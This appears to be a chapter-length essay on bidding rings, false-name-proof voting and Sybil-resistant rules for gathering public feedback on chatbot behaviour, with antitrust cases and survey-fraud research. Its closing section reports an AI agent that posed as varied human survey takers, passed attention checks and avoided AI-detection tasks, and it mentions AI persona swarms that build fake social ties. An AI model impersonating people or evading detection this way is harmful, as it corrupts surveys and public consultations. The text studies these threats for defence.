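The organiser may lose money in a single auction, and an illegal ring may struggle to find someone to act as its banker, as Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues point out in *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements*. The antique dealers in *U.S. v. Pook*, a 1988 case, had no banker. They agreed not to bid against one another in public, then held a secret auction, known as a knockout, for whatever they had bought. The winner shared the difference between the two prices with the other dealers who had bid in the knockout. Nobody had to put up money in advance, but each dealer's share depended on his own knockout bid, which gave him a reason to misstate how much he valued an item.

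### Cheating in second-price and first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, Sam can't profit by breaking the agreement. Ruth still bids $100, so he would have to pay $100 to win a painting that is worth $90 to him.

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so the ring gains only if Ruth lowers hers. If she knows that Tom won't go above $60, she bids $61 and makes $39. Sam can then bid $62 and make $28, which is more than the $19.50 he would get from an equal split of Ruth's profit. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. In an ascending auction, as in a second-price one, Ruth is willing to bid up to her full value, so Sam can't profitably outbid her.

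*Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) likewise finds that a ring that can't control its members' bids can remove all competition among them in a second-price sealed-bid auction, but not in a first-price one. According to *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (Von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988), second-price auctions greatly help a ring even when it picks the wrong winner. For example, if Ruth and Sam choose Sam, he can bid $200. Ruth would then have to pay $200 to take the painting from him, while he pays only Tom's $60 if she keeps to the agreement.

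Bidding rings still form in first-price auctions. Some control the bids directly. In *U.S. v. Brinkley*, a case about a pumping station and pipeline contract, a competitor filled out his own losing bid and gave it to Brinkley to submit. Graham and Marshall had evidence of first-price rings in the United States, but those rings always included every bidder and seemed "rather unstable".

Laboratory experiments suggest that people cooperate more readily than the theory predicts. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* reports that letting two bidders talk before a single sealed-bid auction dramatically changed the outcome, even though nothing they said was binding. In an experiment by Kwasnica that Hendricks and colleagues describe, groups of five bid in repeated first-price auctions. They could talk after the fifth round but couldn't reveal their values or discuss payments. All ten groups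 formed agreements.

### Rings that cannot pay their members

Payments between rivals can expose a bidding ring. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) studies first-price auctions and compares a strong cartel, which can make side payments and exclude newcomers, with a weak cartel, which can't pay its members.

The strong cartel first holds its own auction, called a knockout. If the members are Ruth, Sam and Tom, and Ruth wins the knockout with a bid of $80, only she bids in the real auction. She buys the painting at the reserve price, say $50, and splits the $30 difference equally between Sam and Tom. The painting goes to the member who values it most.

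The weak cartel does best when every member whose value exceeds the reserve price bids exactly that price. The seller then picks a winner at random. Ruth, Sam and Tom each have a one-in-three chance of winning and paying $50, and the winner's value is $83.33 on average instead of $100. Identical bids are also easy to spot. Hendricks and colleagues note that they became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

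A ring that meets in many auctions can use future wins instead of money to reward members who give way. The simplest method is to take turns. A better one lets the member with the highest value win today and favours the others later. In a model with two firms whose costs are either high or low, Athey and Bagwell proved that patient firms can make the full collusive profit this way if they can tell each other their costs. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn found that bidders who neither communicate nor see one another's bids fall well short of that profit.

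### Losing bidders who win together

Under the VCG mechanism, bidders who would all lose if they bid honestly can win by coordinating their bids. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example with two radio licences. A large firm offers $2 billion for the pair and nothing for either alone. Two small firms each value a single licence at $0.5 billion, so they lose if they both bid honestly.

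The small firms instead bid $2 billion each, for different licences, and both win. VCG charges each firm nothing, because the other's bid alone equals the large firm's offer for both licences.

The two real firms are using the same trick that Alice performed with two email addresses. Neither has to pay the other, and neither gains by backing out. But each relies on the other to overbid too. If one bids $2 billion and the other bids only its true value of $0.5 billion, both still win, but the first pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth a third of that.

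The trick fails if the large firm would also pay $1 billion for either licence alone. Each small firm would then owe $1 billion, twice what its licence is worth. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders can never profit by colluding when every bidder regards the items as substitutes. This condition doesn't stop Ruth and Sam, because their ring includes the bidder who would have won anyway.

### What group-strategyproof rules give up

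A group-strategyproof rule gives no coalition a profitable way to misreport, but there is more than one way to define a profit. Let *f* be the rule, *C* a coalition with true preferences t_C, and *R* everyone else's reports. Let u_i be the value of the outcome to member *i*, less what she pays. The strict definition rules out any joint false report t′_C for which

u_i(f(t′_C, R)) ≥ u_i(f(t_C, R)) for every member i

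with a strict gain for at least one. A weaker definition rules out only false reports that make every member strictly better off. If members can pay one another, the rule has to meet a harder test, which is that no false report may raise the coalition's total.

A second-price auction for one item meets the weaker definition, because only one member can win the item and the others gain nothing without payments between members. It fails the strict definition, because Ruth gains $30 when Sam withdraws and Sam loses nothing. The licence auction fails even the weaker definition, because the two small firms each gain $0.5 billion.

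A seller can pass every version by fixing a price in advance and having a copy for everyone who accepts it. No buyer's report then affects anyone else's price or chance of buying. But the seller has to choose the price without learning from the bids how much buyers value the product. If Ruth, Sam and Tom value a computer program at $100, $90 and $60, a price of $60 earns $180, while $61 earns only $122.

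When there is only one item, bidders can gain from a deal even if the price is fixed. Suppose the seller charges $70 for the painting and draws lots between Ruth and Sam. Ruth's expected gain is $15 and Sam's is $10. If she pays him $12 to stay out, she gains $18 for certain and he gains $12. This coalition doesn't harm the seller, who still receives $70.

Che and Kim, whose work Hendricks and colleagues describe, designed auctions in which a ring can't profit even though the auctioneer doesn't know its members' exact values. In theory, the seller earns as much on average as in the best auction without collusion. But losing bidders must also pay, and the auctioneer needs to know the number of bidders, their possible values, and the identities and values of two ring members. The ring must also submit a bid for every member. Bidders would need some way to verify that the auctioneer had charged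 them correctly. Sealed second-price auctions are hard to trust for the same reason.

### Reserve prices, sealed bids and secrecy

Sellers usually rely on simpler defences, such as raising the reserve price to limit how far a ring can push the price down. In Graham and Marshall's model, with three bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, the seller's best reserve is $50 if the bidders compete and about $63 if they all collude. With a $50 reserve, the seller earns $53 on average from competing bidders but only $44 from a ring of all three. Raising the reserve to $63 increases the average revenue from the ring to $47, but the item then goes unsold one time in four instead of one in eight.

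The higher reserve can cost the ring more than collusion saves. Graham and Marshall found that, with such values and fewer than five bidders, members of an all-inclusive ring do worse than if everyone had competed. The ring survives because, once the seller has set the high reserve, each bidder still does better inside it than outside.

Kovacic and colleagues recommend sealed first-price auctions when collusion is a concern. These auctions make bidding rings less stable, but they are not strategyproof. Athey, Levin and Seira studied US Forest Service timber sales and estimated that, if mills colluded 18% of the time, sealed auctions would bring in substantially more than open ones. Part of the advantage came from small loggers, who entered sealed auctions more often.

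Publishing the bids lets bidders check the auctioneer's work, but it also lets a ring see which member broke its agreement. New York's transport department published every bid and bidder's name in its road-building auctions, which made it easier for a suspected ring on Long Island to enforce its agreement. Marshall and Marx's *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* shows that the rules for disclosing bids and registering bidders can completely prevent some kinds of collusion in ascending and second-price auctions, or unintentionally make them easier.

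### Inside a ring of stamp dealers

The best record of a ring's internal workings comes from eleven wholesale stamp dealers who colluded for 15 to 20 years, mainly at New York auctions, until 1997. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) used data from the state's antitrust investigators to analyse more than 1,700 of the ring's knockouts, the private auctions members held among themselves. Before each public auction, members sent sealed bids to a taxi driver, whom they paid $30 an hour plus a fee per auction. He identified the highest bidder for each lot and usually bid on that dealer's behalf, up to the amount the dealer had bid in the knockout.

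At a sale in June 1997, the ring bought one lot for $6,750 after these knockout bids:

| Dealer | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

The payments divide the gap between the auction price and the bids one step at a time. B's bid was $750 above the auction price. A kept half of this, and B and G shared the other half. G's bid was $500 above B's, so A kept another $250 and G received another $250. J got nothing because his bid was below the auction price.

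If G had bid $8,800, he would still have lost the knockout but would have received $837.50. Members therefore had a reason to bid more than the stamps were worth to them. Because the winning knockout bid also set the driver's limit, these inflated bids sometimes pushed the real auction price above its competitive level. Accounting for this effect roughly halved Asker's estimate of the damage to sellers when the ring won. The damage to honest rival bidders, who overpaid or lost lots they should have won, may have been at least as large.

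In 1919, when bidding rings were still legal in Britain, 81 booksellers formed one to buy the library of Ruxley Lodge. They paid £3,161 at the auction, then resold the books among themselves in private auctions called knockouts, held in at least four rounds with fewer and fewer participants. The knockouts raised another £10,292, so the seller received less than a quarter of what the ring's members were willing to pay.

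### Finding rings in bid data

Statistical screens flag bids that the bidders' costs can't explain. Hendricks and colleagues describe how Porter and Zona screened the Long Island road auctions of 1979 to 1985. Among honest firms, the same cost factors explained both the lowest bids and the ranking of the losing bids. Among five firms that court cases had linked to bid rigging, the losing bids followed a different pattern from the lowest bids, as they would if the firms had submitted them only for show.

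The other study covers school milk in Ohio. An honest dairy bid about half a cent more per half-pint for each extra 50 miles to the school, on a price of about 13 cents. Two of the three accused dairies near Cincinnati bid less for more distant schools, which suggests that they were fixing nearby contracts and competing for distant ones. Collusion raised the price of milk by about 6.5%.

Losses from collusion vary widely. Baldwin, Marshall and Richard estimated that it cost the Forest Service 7.9% of its revenue across 108 timber sales in the Pacific Northwest, but 52.9% in the 13 sales with especially low winning bids. Bidding rings can also raise prices on contracts they don't win. Caoui (2021), in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging*, found that the largest dairy outside a Texas milk ring charged more when it bid against the ring. Per contract, outsiders' higher bids did at least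 35% as much damage as the ring itself.

Bajari and Ye tested whether two firms' bids still moved together after allowing for known costs, which shouldn't happen if the firms are competing. The tests singled out three construction firms in the Midwest as a possible ring, but Bajari and Ye warned that unmeasured costs could produce the same result. An older survey, *Detecting Cartels*, described economic analysis as largely "a non-player" in the discovery of cartels. A dealer outside the stamp ring alerted the authorities to it.

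These screens would be harder to apply to opinions. Investigators can measure the distance from a dairy to a school, but they have no comparable measure of how a labeler should judge an answer about tax law. People with similar politics also give similar answers without colluding.

### Why one owner has an easier task

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel has to agree on terms, detect members who break them, and punish those members. A bidding ring can fail even to agree on terms. Hendricks, Porter and Tan studied auctions in which the item has the same unknown value to everyone, such as drilling rights. A bidder whose survey looks promising may refuse to join a ring, because the other members would bid so aggressively in the ring's knockout auction that she would pay more in total than without a ring.

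Rings also have difficulty dividing the gain. Equal shares attract members who contribute little, so rings often contain smaller rings that keep more for the stronger bidders. The stamp dealers expelled one early member because they felt he was interested only in collecting side payments. Any member could also inform on the ring. Between 1970 and 2005, the maximum US prison sentence for cartel offences rose from one year to ten, and prosecutors strengthened the leniency programmes that reward members who confess.

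Some of these difficulties disappear when a coalition's members all want the same result. Ruth and Sam both want a painting that only one of them can have, but four people who want a chatbot to give opinions on tax law all benefit if it does. They have no prize to divide and little reason to betray one another.

A single owner of many identities faces none of the difficulties of a real coalition. She knows her own preferences, keeps the whole gain, and has no accomplice who might cheat or confess. In the licence auction, each of the two small firms risked losing $1 billion if its partner bid honestly. One owner using both names would avoid that risk because she would submit both bids herself. Sealed first-price bidding and leniency programmes weaken a ring by giving its members reasons to betray it, so they offer no protection against one person using several identities.

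## Votes without payments

People who compare chatbot answers or vote on principles don't bid for the result, so voting models most AI feedback better than an auction does. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo point out in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (2011) that using false names is less risky without payments, since a voter who casts a second ballot for her favourite option has little to lose.

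### Majority rule stops coalitions but not extra accounts

Majority voting between two options withstands any coalition of real voters who don't pay one another. In the ten-person vote on tax questions, the four people who want opinions gain nothing by coordinating, since each already votes that way. They would need votes from some of the other six to win, and those people would be voting for the outcome they like less. The argument holds for any number of voters, so the rule is group-strategyproof.

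Yet one of the four can win alone with three extra accounts. Group-strategyproofness limits what people can achieve by misusing their own votes, but it doesn't stop them from adding fake ones. Resistance to false names doesn't imply resistance to coalitions either. For example, selling all the items in an auction as one bundle stops false bidders but not bidding rings.

### The best rule when identities are free

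Flipping a coin without looking at the votes is false-name-proof, because no ballot has any effect. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out how much better a rule can do when voters can freely create extra identities. He considered rules that treat the options alike and never reward a voter for abstaining. With two options, the best such rule is the unanimity rule, which selects an option if every vote is for it and otherwise flips a fair coin.

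Conitzer and Yokoo go through the cases for a voter who prefers A:

- If nobody else has voted for B, her one honest vote makes A win.
- If other people have voted for both options, the coin decides whatever she does.
- If other people have voted only for B, her vote for A forces a coin flip, and further votes add nothing.

A voter never needs a second account, but the size of a majority no longer matters. If A gets 100 votes and B gets one, A wins only half the time.

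To see why no rule can do better, suppose options A and B have one vote each. A rule that treats them alike must give each a one-half chance of winning. If a second vote for A raised A's chance, A's supporter would open another account and cast it. A rule that removes this incentive must therefore keep A's chance at one half when the vote is two to one. The same reasoning applies to each further vote, so A's chance is still one half at a hundred votes to one. The argument doesn't apply to a unanimous vote, because the first honest ballot already makes A certain to win and a second can't raise its chance.

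The results are worse with three or more options, because the best rule then draws two at random, ignoring the votes, and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Suppose people rank four candidate answers, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 survey, and everyone puts the same answer first. That answer wins only half the time, because the random pair leaves it out the other half. If one person then opens an account and ranks it last, its chance of winning falls to one quarter, the same as if the winner were picked at random from all four.

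*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that a rule can't block even the crudest attack, in which a voter submits copies of her own ballot, if it uses no randomness, treats the options alike and never rewards abstention. If the rule blocks this attack, a copy can't improve the result for the voter. It can't make the result worse for her either, because then the person casting the copy would do better to abstain. If she is never indifferent between two outcomes, the copy therefore can't change the result. A hundred identical ballots then have the same effect as one, so the rule has to treat 100 votes against one like a tie. It can't break that tie without using randomness or favouring one of the options.

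Rules that favour an option need not be random, but they are still extreme. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Fioravanti and Massó about votes that select a set of items, such as the principles in a constitution. If the rule is strategyproof, false-name-proof and able to produce any set, each item is selected either when at least one person votes for it or only when everyone does. In a public consultation, one person could therefore add a principle that everyone else rejects, or block one that everyone else wants.

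Even that result assumes that a person who likes a principle by itself also wants it alongside any others. But principles for a chatbot often conflict. Someone might be happy with either "give a clear opinion" or "set out both sides", but not with both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that once voters can have such preferences, no rule can simultaneously block duplicate ballots, avoid rewarding abstention, treat the items alike, allow every possible set, and use only each voter's favourite set.

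### When each extra identity has a cost

These results assume that people can create identities for nothing, but an extra account takes some effort and sometimes money. In an online poll to choose the New Seven Wonders of the World, people could buy additional votes, although Conitzer and Yokoo note that voting again with another email address was much cheaper.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found the best rule for choosing between two options when each extra vote has a cost. They measure the cost, *c*, as a share of the stake, which is what a voter gains if her favourite wins rather than loses. Under majority rule, a vote that breaks a tie raises her favourite's chance of winning from one half to one. That vote is worth half the stake to her, so majority rule is safe against fake identities only if *c* is at least 0.5.

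A smaller cost is enough if each vote changes the odds only slightly. When both options have some votes and A is level or ahead, the rule is

P(A wins) = min{1, 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)}

When *c* is 0.01, A has a 50% chance of winning with a tie, 51% with a lead of one vote, and 100% with a lead of 50. An extra vote never adds more than 0.01 to the chance of winning, so nobody gains by paying 0.01 of the stake or more for it. A unanimous vote still makes the outcome certain.

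No safe rule that treats the options alike and never rewards abstention can follow the majority more closely than this one. Such a rule must give each option one half in a tie, and if any further vote added more than *c*, some voter would gain by buying it.

The drawback is that the less popular option often wins when the lead is small. If A is ahead by 25 votes, B still wins 25% of the time. In the ten-person vote, with six votes to four, the balanced answer would have only a 52% chance of winning. This happens less as more people vote. If 10,000 people split 52% to 48%, the larger side leads by 400 votes and is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer proved that, as the electorate grows, the chance of choosing what an honest majority would have chosen approaches one.

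The rule therefore suits a question that thousands of people answer, such as whether to adopt a principle. It works much less well for comparing two chatbot answers if only a few labelers see each pair, because in a two-to-one vote, the answer with two votes would have only a 51% chance of being chosen.

A more serious difficulty is that *c* depends on the manipulator's stake as well as on the price of an account. Suppose an extra account costs $1. For a user who would pay $20 to get her way, *c* is 0.05. For a firm that expects $1 million in extra sales if the chatbot recommends its product, *c* is one millionth. To remove the firm's incentive, the organiser would have to set the rule for that cost, and an option would then need a lead of 500,000 votes to be certain of winning. The organiser needs a figure that nobody's cost falls below, though he doesn't need to know everyone's cost.

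People who want the same result can also share the expense of extra votes. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If only one of A's supporters buys an extra vote, she gains nothing, because it raises A's chance by 0.15 and costs her 0.15. If both supporters buy one, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each gains 0.3 and pays 0.15.

To prevent this, the rule has to limit the effect of each vote further. If *k* people support A, they can split the cost of one more vote, so that vote must raise A's chance of winning by at most *c*/*k*. Wagman and Conitzer show that this limit removes the advantage of a large electorate. With *c* at 0.1 and neither side expected to attract more than two thirds of voters, the rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time, even as the number of voters grows without limit. The members of a political group all benefit if a chatbot adopts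 their view, and they can easily divide the work of opening accounts. The more encouraging result does not apply to them, because it covers only people who act alone.

When a voting rule uses chance, voters also need a reason to trust that the draw was fair, because an organiser who runs it in private can repeat it until he likes the result.

### Protecting the status quo

The rules so far treat the options alike. Another approach favors the status quo, the policy that applies if nothing changes. In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option, because otherwise whoever sets up the vote has in effect vetoed it. In an example they cite, nine voters give three proposals four, three and two first-choice votes. The proposal with four wins under the usual rule, although the other five voters would all prefer the status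 quo.

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use the status quo as a defence against fake voters. They accept that some Sybil identities will get through, and they assume that the organiser can estimate their share of the votes, σ. They then require two properties:

- *Safety*: the rule replaces the status quo only with an outcome that the genuine voters would have chosen by themselves under a standard rule such as majority voting.
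- *Liveness*: the genuine voters can replace the status quo if enough of them agree, however the Sybils vote.

Keeping the status quo forever would be perfectly safe, which is why liveness is necessary too.

Suppose a developer proposes a change to a chatbot's rules and receives 100 votes, 20 of them from Sybils. In the worst case for safety, all 20 Sybils support the change. If exactly half of the 80 genuine voters also support it, it has 60 votes without a genuine majority. The developer should therefore adopt it only if it gets more than 60. In general, the share of votes in favour has to exceed

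σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

which is a simple majority plus half the Sybil share. With any lower threshold, the Sybils could push through a change that most genuine voters oppose.

The worst case for liveness is that all the Sybils vote against the change. The genuine voters hold a share of 1 − σ, so they can pass it only if

1 − σ > 1/2 + σ/2

which means that σ has to be below one third. When Sybils cast a third of the votes, the threshold is two thirds. The genuine voters hold exactly two thirds and can't exceed it even if they all agree. The Sybils then have a veto, though they still can't force a change.

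The calculation assumes every genuine person votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to cases where some people abstain. Its mechanism adds imaginary votes for the status quo and then takes an ordinary majority. In the example, 20 imaginary votes against the change bring the total to 120, so the change again needs more than 60.

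Abstention makes both properties harder to secure, because the people who abstain may all oppose the change. Suppose that, of 100 identities, ten are Sybils and 90 are genuine people, 30 of whom abstain. To be sure that most of the 90 want the change, the developer needs more than 55 votes in favour, since ten could come from Sybils and 45 is only half of 90. The 60 genuine voters can supply enough votes. If 40 people abstain instead, the 50 remaining genuine voters are too few, even if they all vote in favour.

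If μ is the share of identities that abstain, safety and liveness are both possible only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better. The table applies these formulas. Its second and third columns assume that everyone votes, and each figure in them is a share that supporters must exceed.

| Sybil share of identities | Share of all votes needed | Share of genuine voters needed if all Sybils oppose | Abstention has to stay below |
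|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% | 35% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% | 5% |

Real turnout is often far too low for this guarantee. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Nearly all users of a popular chatbot would abstain from an open consultation about it.

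The condition is easier to meet if the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine population. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes, however few people take part. A recruited panel can come close to a random sample, but an open web page attracts whoever cares most. The developer of an open page therefore can't assume that the majority who didn't vote would have voted the same way.

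Sybils are harder to guard against when voters choose among several proposals. Suppose genuine votes for one proposal make up 40% of the total, genuine votes for a second make up slightly less, and Sybils cast the rest. If the Sybils all back the second proposal, it gets 60%. Adding enough imaginary votes to stop it would also prevent genuine voters from making changes. Meir and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the status quo unless one proposal exceeds the threshold of 1/2 + σ/2 by itself. This restores the one-third limit, though the status quo may survive even when nobody votes for it. For a package of separate yes-or-no changes, the developer can apply the threshold to each change and keep the same guarantee.

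This approach relies on a status quo, which is easier to identify for some choices about model behaviour than for others. For a proposed amendment to a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the status quo is clearly the current text, but a comparison between two newly generated answers has none. A first constitution is an intermediate case. Shapiro and Talmon would treat having no constitution as the default, but a chatbot without written principles still behaves in ways that depend on its earlier training.

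The default also favours whoever set it. If the company wrote the current rules, a high threshold protects them from the public as well as from Sybils. It would also protect a rule that Sybils had passed in an earlier vote.

The Sybil share is harder to estimate. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their social media profiles, and adding a margin of safety. If the developer estimates 10% when the true share is 20%, he will set the threshold at 55%. A change can then pass with 56 votes out of 100, even though only 36 of the 80 genuine voters voted for it. The share can also change from vote to vote. Because people can still gain from extra accounts under the rule, a vote on a subject that matters to an organised group will probably attract more Sybils than a vote on tone or formatting. The guarantee therefore depends on some other measure,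 such as identity checks, to limit the number of Sybils.

### Ratings on a scale

Some questions about a chatbot are matters of degree, such as the 0-to-10 rating of how readily it should give opinions. Economists call people's preferences on such a question single-peaked if each person has an ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. They often describe the problem of choosing a result as deciding where on a street to build a public facility that everyone wants close to home.

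Without false names, the median is an excellent rule for single-peaked preferences because it is group-strategyproof and minimizes the total distance between the result and people's ideal points. A person whose ideal is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, since her rating is already on the high side, but she can raise it by adding ratings. In the ten-person example, six people want 3 and four want 7, so the median is 3. If one of the four opens three more accounts and enters 7 from each, seven of the 13 ratings are 7 and the median rises to 7.

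Todo and colleagues identified every rule without randomness that withstands this attack, provided that it ignores who submitted which rating and always picks a point between the lowest and highest ratings. Each such rule has a default point, α, that the organiser fixes before the vote. If α lies between the lowest and highest ratings, it wins. Otherwise the rating closest to α wins. In symbols, with *n* ratings,

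result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α, …, α), with n − 1 copies of α

Suppose the default is 5. In the ten-person example, the result is 5, and it stays there however many accounts anyone adds. If all the ratings lie between 6 and 9, the result is 6. A person who wants 8 can't move it closer to 8 by adding ratings, and a false rating below 6 would only move it further away. This is much like the unanimity rule. The default moves only when everyone wants to move it in the same direction, and only as far as the most reluctant person wants. If the default is at the bottom of the scale, the result is always the lowest rating, and if it is at the top, the result is always the highest.

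Only the most extreme ratings can affect the result, so the rule may ignore nearly everyone. Suppose 99 people want 10, one wants 0, and the lowest rating wins. The result is 0, and the total distance between the result and what people wanted is 990 points. The median would have been 10, with a total distance of 10 points. Todo and colleagues proved that, for every false-name-proof rule, the worst-case ratio between its total distance and the lowest possible total grows in proportion to the number of people. Adding randomness helps only a little. One false-name-proof rule picks the lowest rating a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time, and the midpoint between them half the time. Its average total distance in this example is 500 points.

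These rules compare better if the aim is to protect the person who ends up furthest from her ideal. In the same example, the best result by that standard is 5, which puts nobody more than 5 points away. Picking the lowest rating puts people at most 10 points away, twice as far. No strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee better than twice the best possible distance, so protecting against false names does not worsen the guarantee. Todo and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, every false-name-proof rule is also group-strategyproof, meaning that it withstands coalitions.

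An organiser who can keep the Sybil share below one third can use a more responsive rule. Shahaf and colleagues protect the current setting by discarding some of the most extreme ratings on the side the median would move towards. Meir and colleagues show that adding imaginary ratings at the current setting has the same effect. Suppose the current setting is 3. Of 80 genuine people, 45 want to keep it and 35 want 7, while 20 Sybils also enter 7. The ordinary median would be 7, because 55 of the 100 ratings are 7. Adding 20 imaginary ratings of 3 makes it 65 for 3 against 55 for 7, so the setting stays at 3. If 65 of the genuine people wanted 7, the setting would change to 7 even if all the Sybils entered 3.

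Single-peaked preferences are a reasonable assumption for the length of an answer or the strength of a warning, but less so when a compromise is worse than either extreme. A user with a medical question may prefer a full answer, then a plain refusal that sends her to a doctor, and like a vague half-answer least. Her preferences then have two peaks on a scale from refusal to full answer, and the guarantees for these rules no longer apply to her.

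## Making identities scarce

If extra accounts take no money or effort to create, the voting rules that remain safe ignore most of the votes. More useful rules work only if each extra account takes real money or effort, or if the share of fake accounts is limited. An organiser can try to create these conditions before counting any votes by checking documents, examining the links between accounts, choosing whom to invite, or requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person.

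### Checking some of the voters

Checking everybody's documents is expensive and drives people away. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed collecting the votes first and then checking only some of the voters. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the procedure for a majority vote between A and B:

1. Count the votes. Suppose A is ahead and B has *n* votes.
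2. Ask *n* + 1 of A's voters for identifying documents.
3. If they all respond with valid documents, and no two are the same person, A wins.
4. Otherwise, remove every identity that stayed silent and start again with the remaining votes. If B is now ahead, B's voters face the check.

A person with several accounts can respond for only one of them, because using the same documents twice would expose her. The organiser can't trace the owner of an account that doesn't respond, so he can only remove it.

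In the ten-person vote on tax questions, one supporter of opinions opened three extra accounts and turned a six-to-four defeat into a seven-to-six win. The organiser now asks all seven apparent supporters of opinions for documents. The woman with four accounts can respond for only one and loses the other three, so the balanced answer leads by six to four. The organiser then checks five of the six supporters of the balanced answer. All five respond, and the balanced answer wins.

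One participant may be able to own a set of two or more identities and gain from using them instead of a single identity. In general, a checking procedure removes every incentive to use false names if and only if it asks at least two identities in each such set for documents. If A leads by *n* + *l* votes to *n*, any *l* + 1 votes for A form such a set. A cheat who had cast only *l* of them would have won with one honest vote anyway. Checking *n* + 1 of A's voters leaves *l* − 1 unchecked, so any *l* + 1 of them include at least two who were checked. With one check fewer, a cheat could own all the unchecked votes and one checked vote, and she would pass the check.

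The saving depends on the margin. If A wins by 900 votes to 100, the organiser needs to check only 101 people out of 1,000. If A wins by 5,200 to 4,800, the organiser needs to check 4,801 out of 10,000.

The method doesn't save much work in RLHF, because a reward model is affected by the size of a majority as well as by which side wins. Any two votes for the same answer could come from one person who gained by voting twice, so the organiser would have to check almost everyone. Honest people who refuse to show documents also lose their votes, and the check starts with the leading side. On a subject that people prefer to discuss anonymously, these refusals alone could change the result.

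### Fake accounts in a social network

In 2009, Facebook polled its users about its new terms of use. A user could easily create fake accounts and link them to one another and to her own account. But other people would probably reject friend requests from accounts they didn't recognise, so her real account would be the only connection between the fakes and everybody else. Removing her account would disconnect the fakes from the rest of the network, which makes it a vertex cut of size one in graph theory.

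Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues (2010) proposed excluding accounts that a small cut separates from trusted ones, meaning that removing a few accounts would disconnect the two groups. The organiser needs some trusted accounts to start from, because a manipulator could build a fake network as large and complex as the real one. If two people conspire, they can link the fakes to both of their real accounts, so the cut contains two accounts. The organiser therefore estimates *k*, the largest number of people likely to conspire, and removes every account that a cut of *k* or fewer accounts separates from the trusted ones. The organiser repeats this until there is nothing left to remove, because fake accounts removed in one round may have supplied the links that kept other accounts in.

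The method also excludes honest people with few connections. Suppose *k* is 2 and a woman uses the network only to keep in touch with her two grandchildren. Unless one of the grandchildren has a trusted account, the two of them form a cut of size two, and she loses her vote. To guard against a political group with 200 members willing to conspire, the organiser would have to exclude everyone who has 200 or fewer contacts and no trusted ones.

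In *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks*, Brill, Conitzer and colleagues combine the opinions of people in a network into a recommendation, and require that one user's fake accounts never reduce the weight of anybody else's opinion.

These defences assume that fake accounts struggle to make real friends, but AI may weaken that assumption. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises an article in *Science* about AI persona swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, join communities, and coordinate while varying what they write. A persona that has chatted with members of a hobby group for months is more likely than a new account to have its friend requests accepted, and each link to another real person makes the cut larger.

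### Panels and random invitations

On an open web page, anyone can take part as often as they like. With a recruited panel, such as the one behind Anthropic's public constitution, the organiser decides whom to ask. Suppose a panel has 100,000 real members and the organiser invites 1,000 accounts at random. If a manipulator adds 50 fake accounts, an average of about 0.5 will be invited. She would need about 3,000 fake accounts to get 30 into the sample, whereas 30 would be enough on an open page. The panel loses this advantage if it offers each survey to whoever responds first.

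In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) argues that surveys are probably immune to fake respondents if they pick telephone numbers or postal addresses at random. He sees the greatest risk in surveys that anyone online can join.

Panels can still contain duplicate or purchased accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found a global industry for making money from surveys. People exchanged advice on getting into surveys and used Facebook to buy and sell worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Many apparent bots were actually people in other countries who spoke little English.

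Screening removes only some bogus respondents. The Pew Research Center tested attention-check questions, an automated prescreening service and voter-file matching in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults, according to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026). Mercer concludes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but that no single method reliably solved the problem.

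### AI agents that answer surveys

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it click and type in a browser. Westwood built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a new age, income, education and home state for each trial. It remembered its earlier answers, took a realistic time to read, and made typing errors. It failed ten of 6,000 standard attention checks. To detect AI, researchers sometimes set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined to try these 97.7% of the time.

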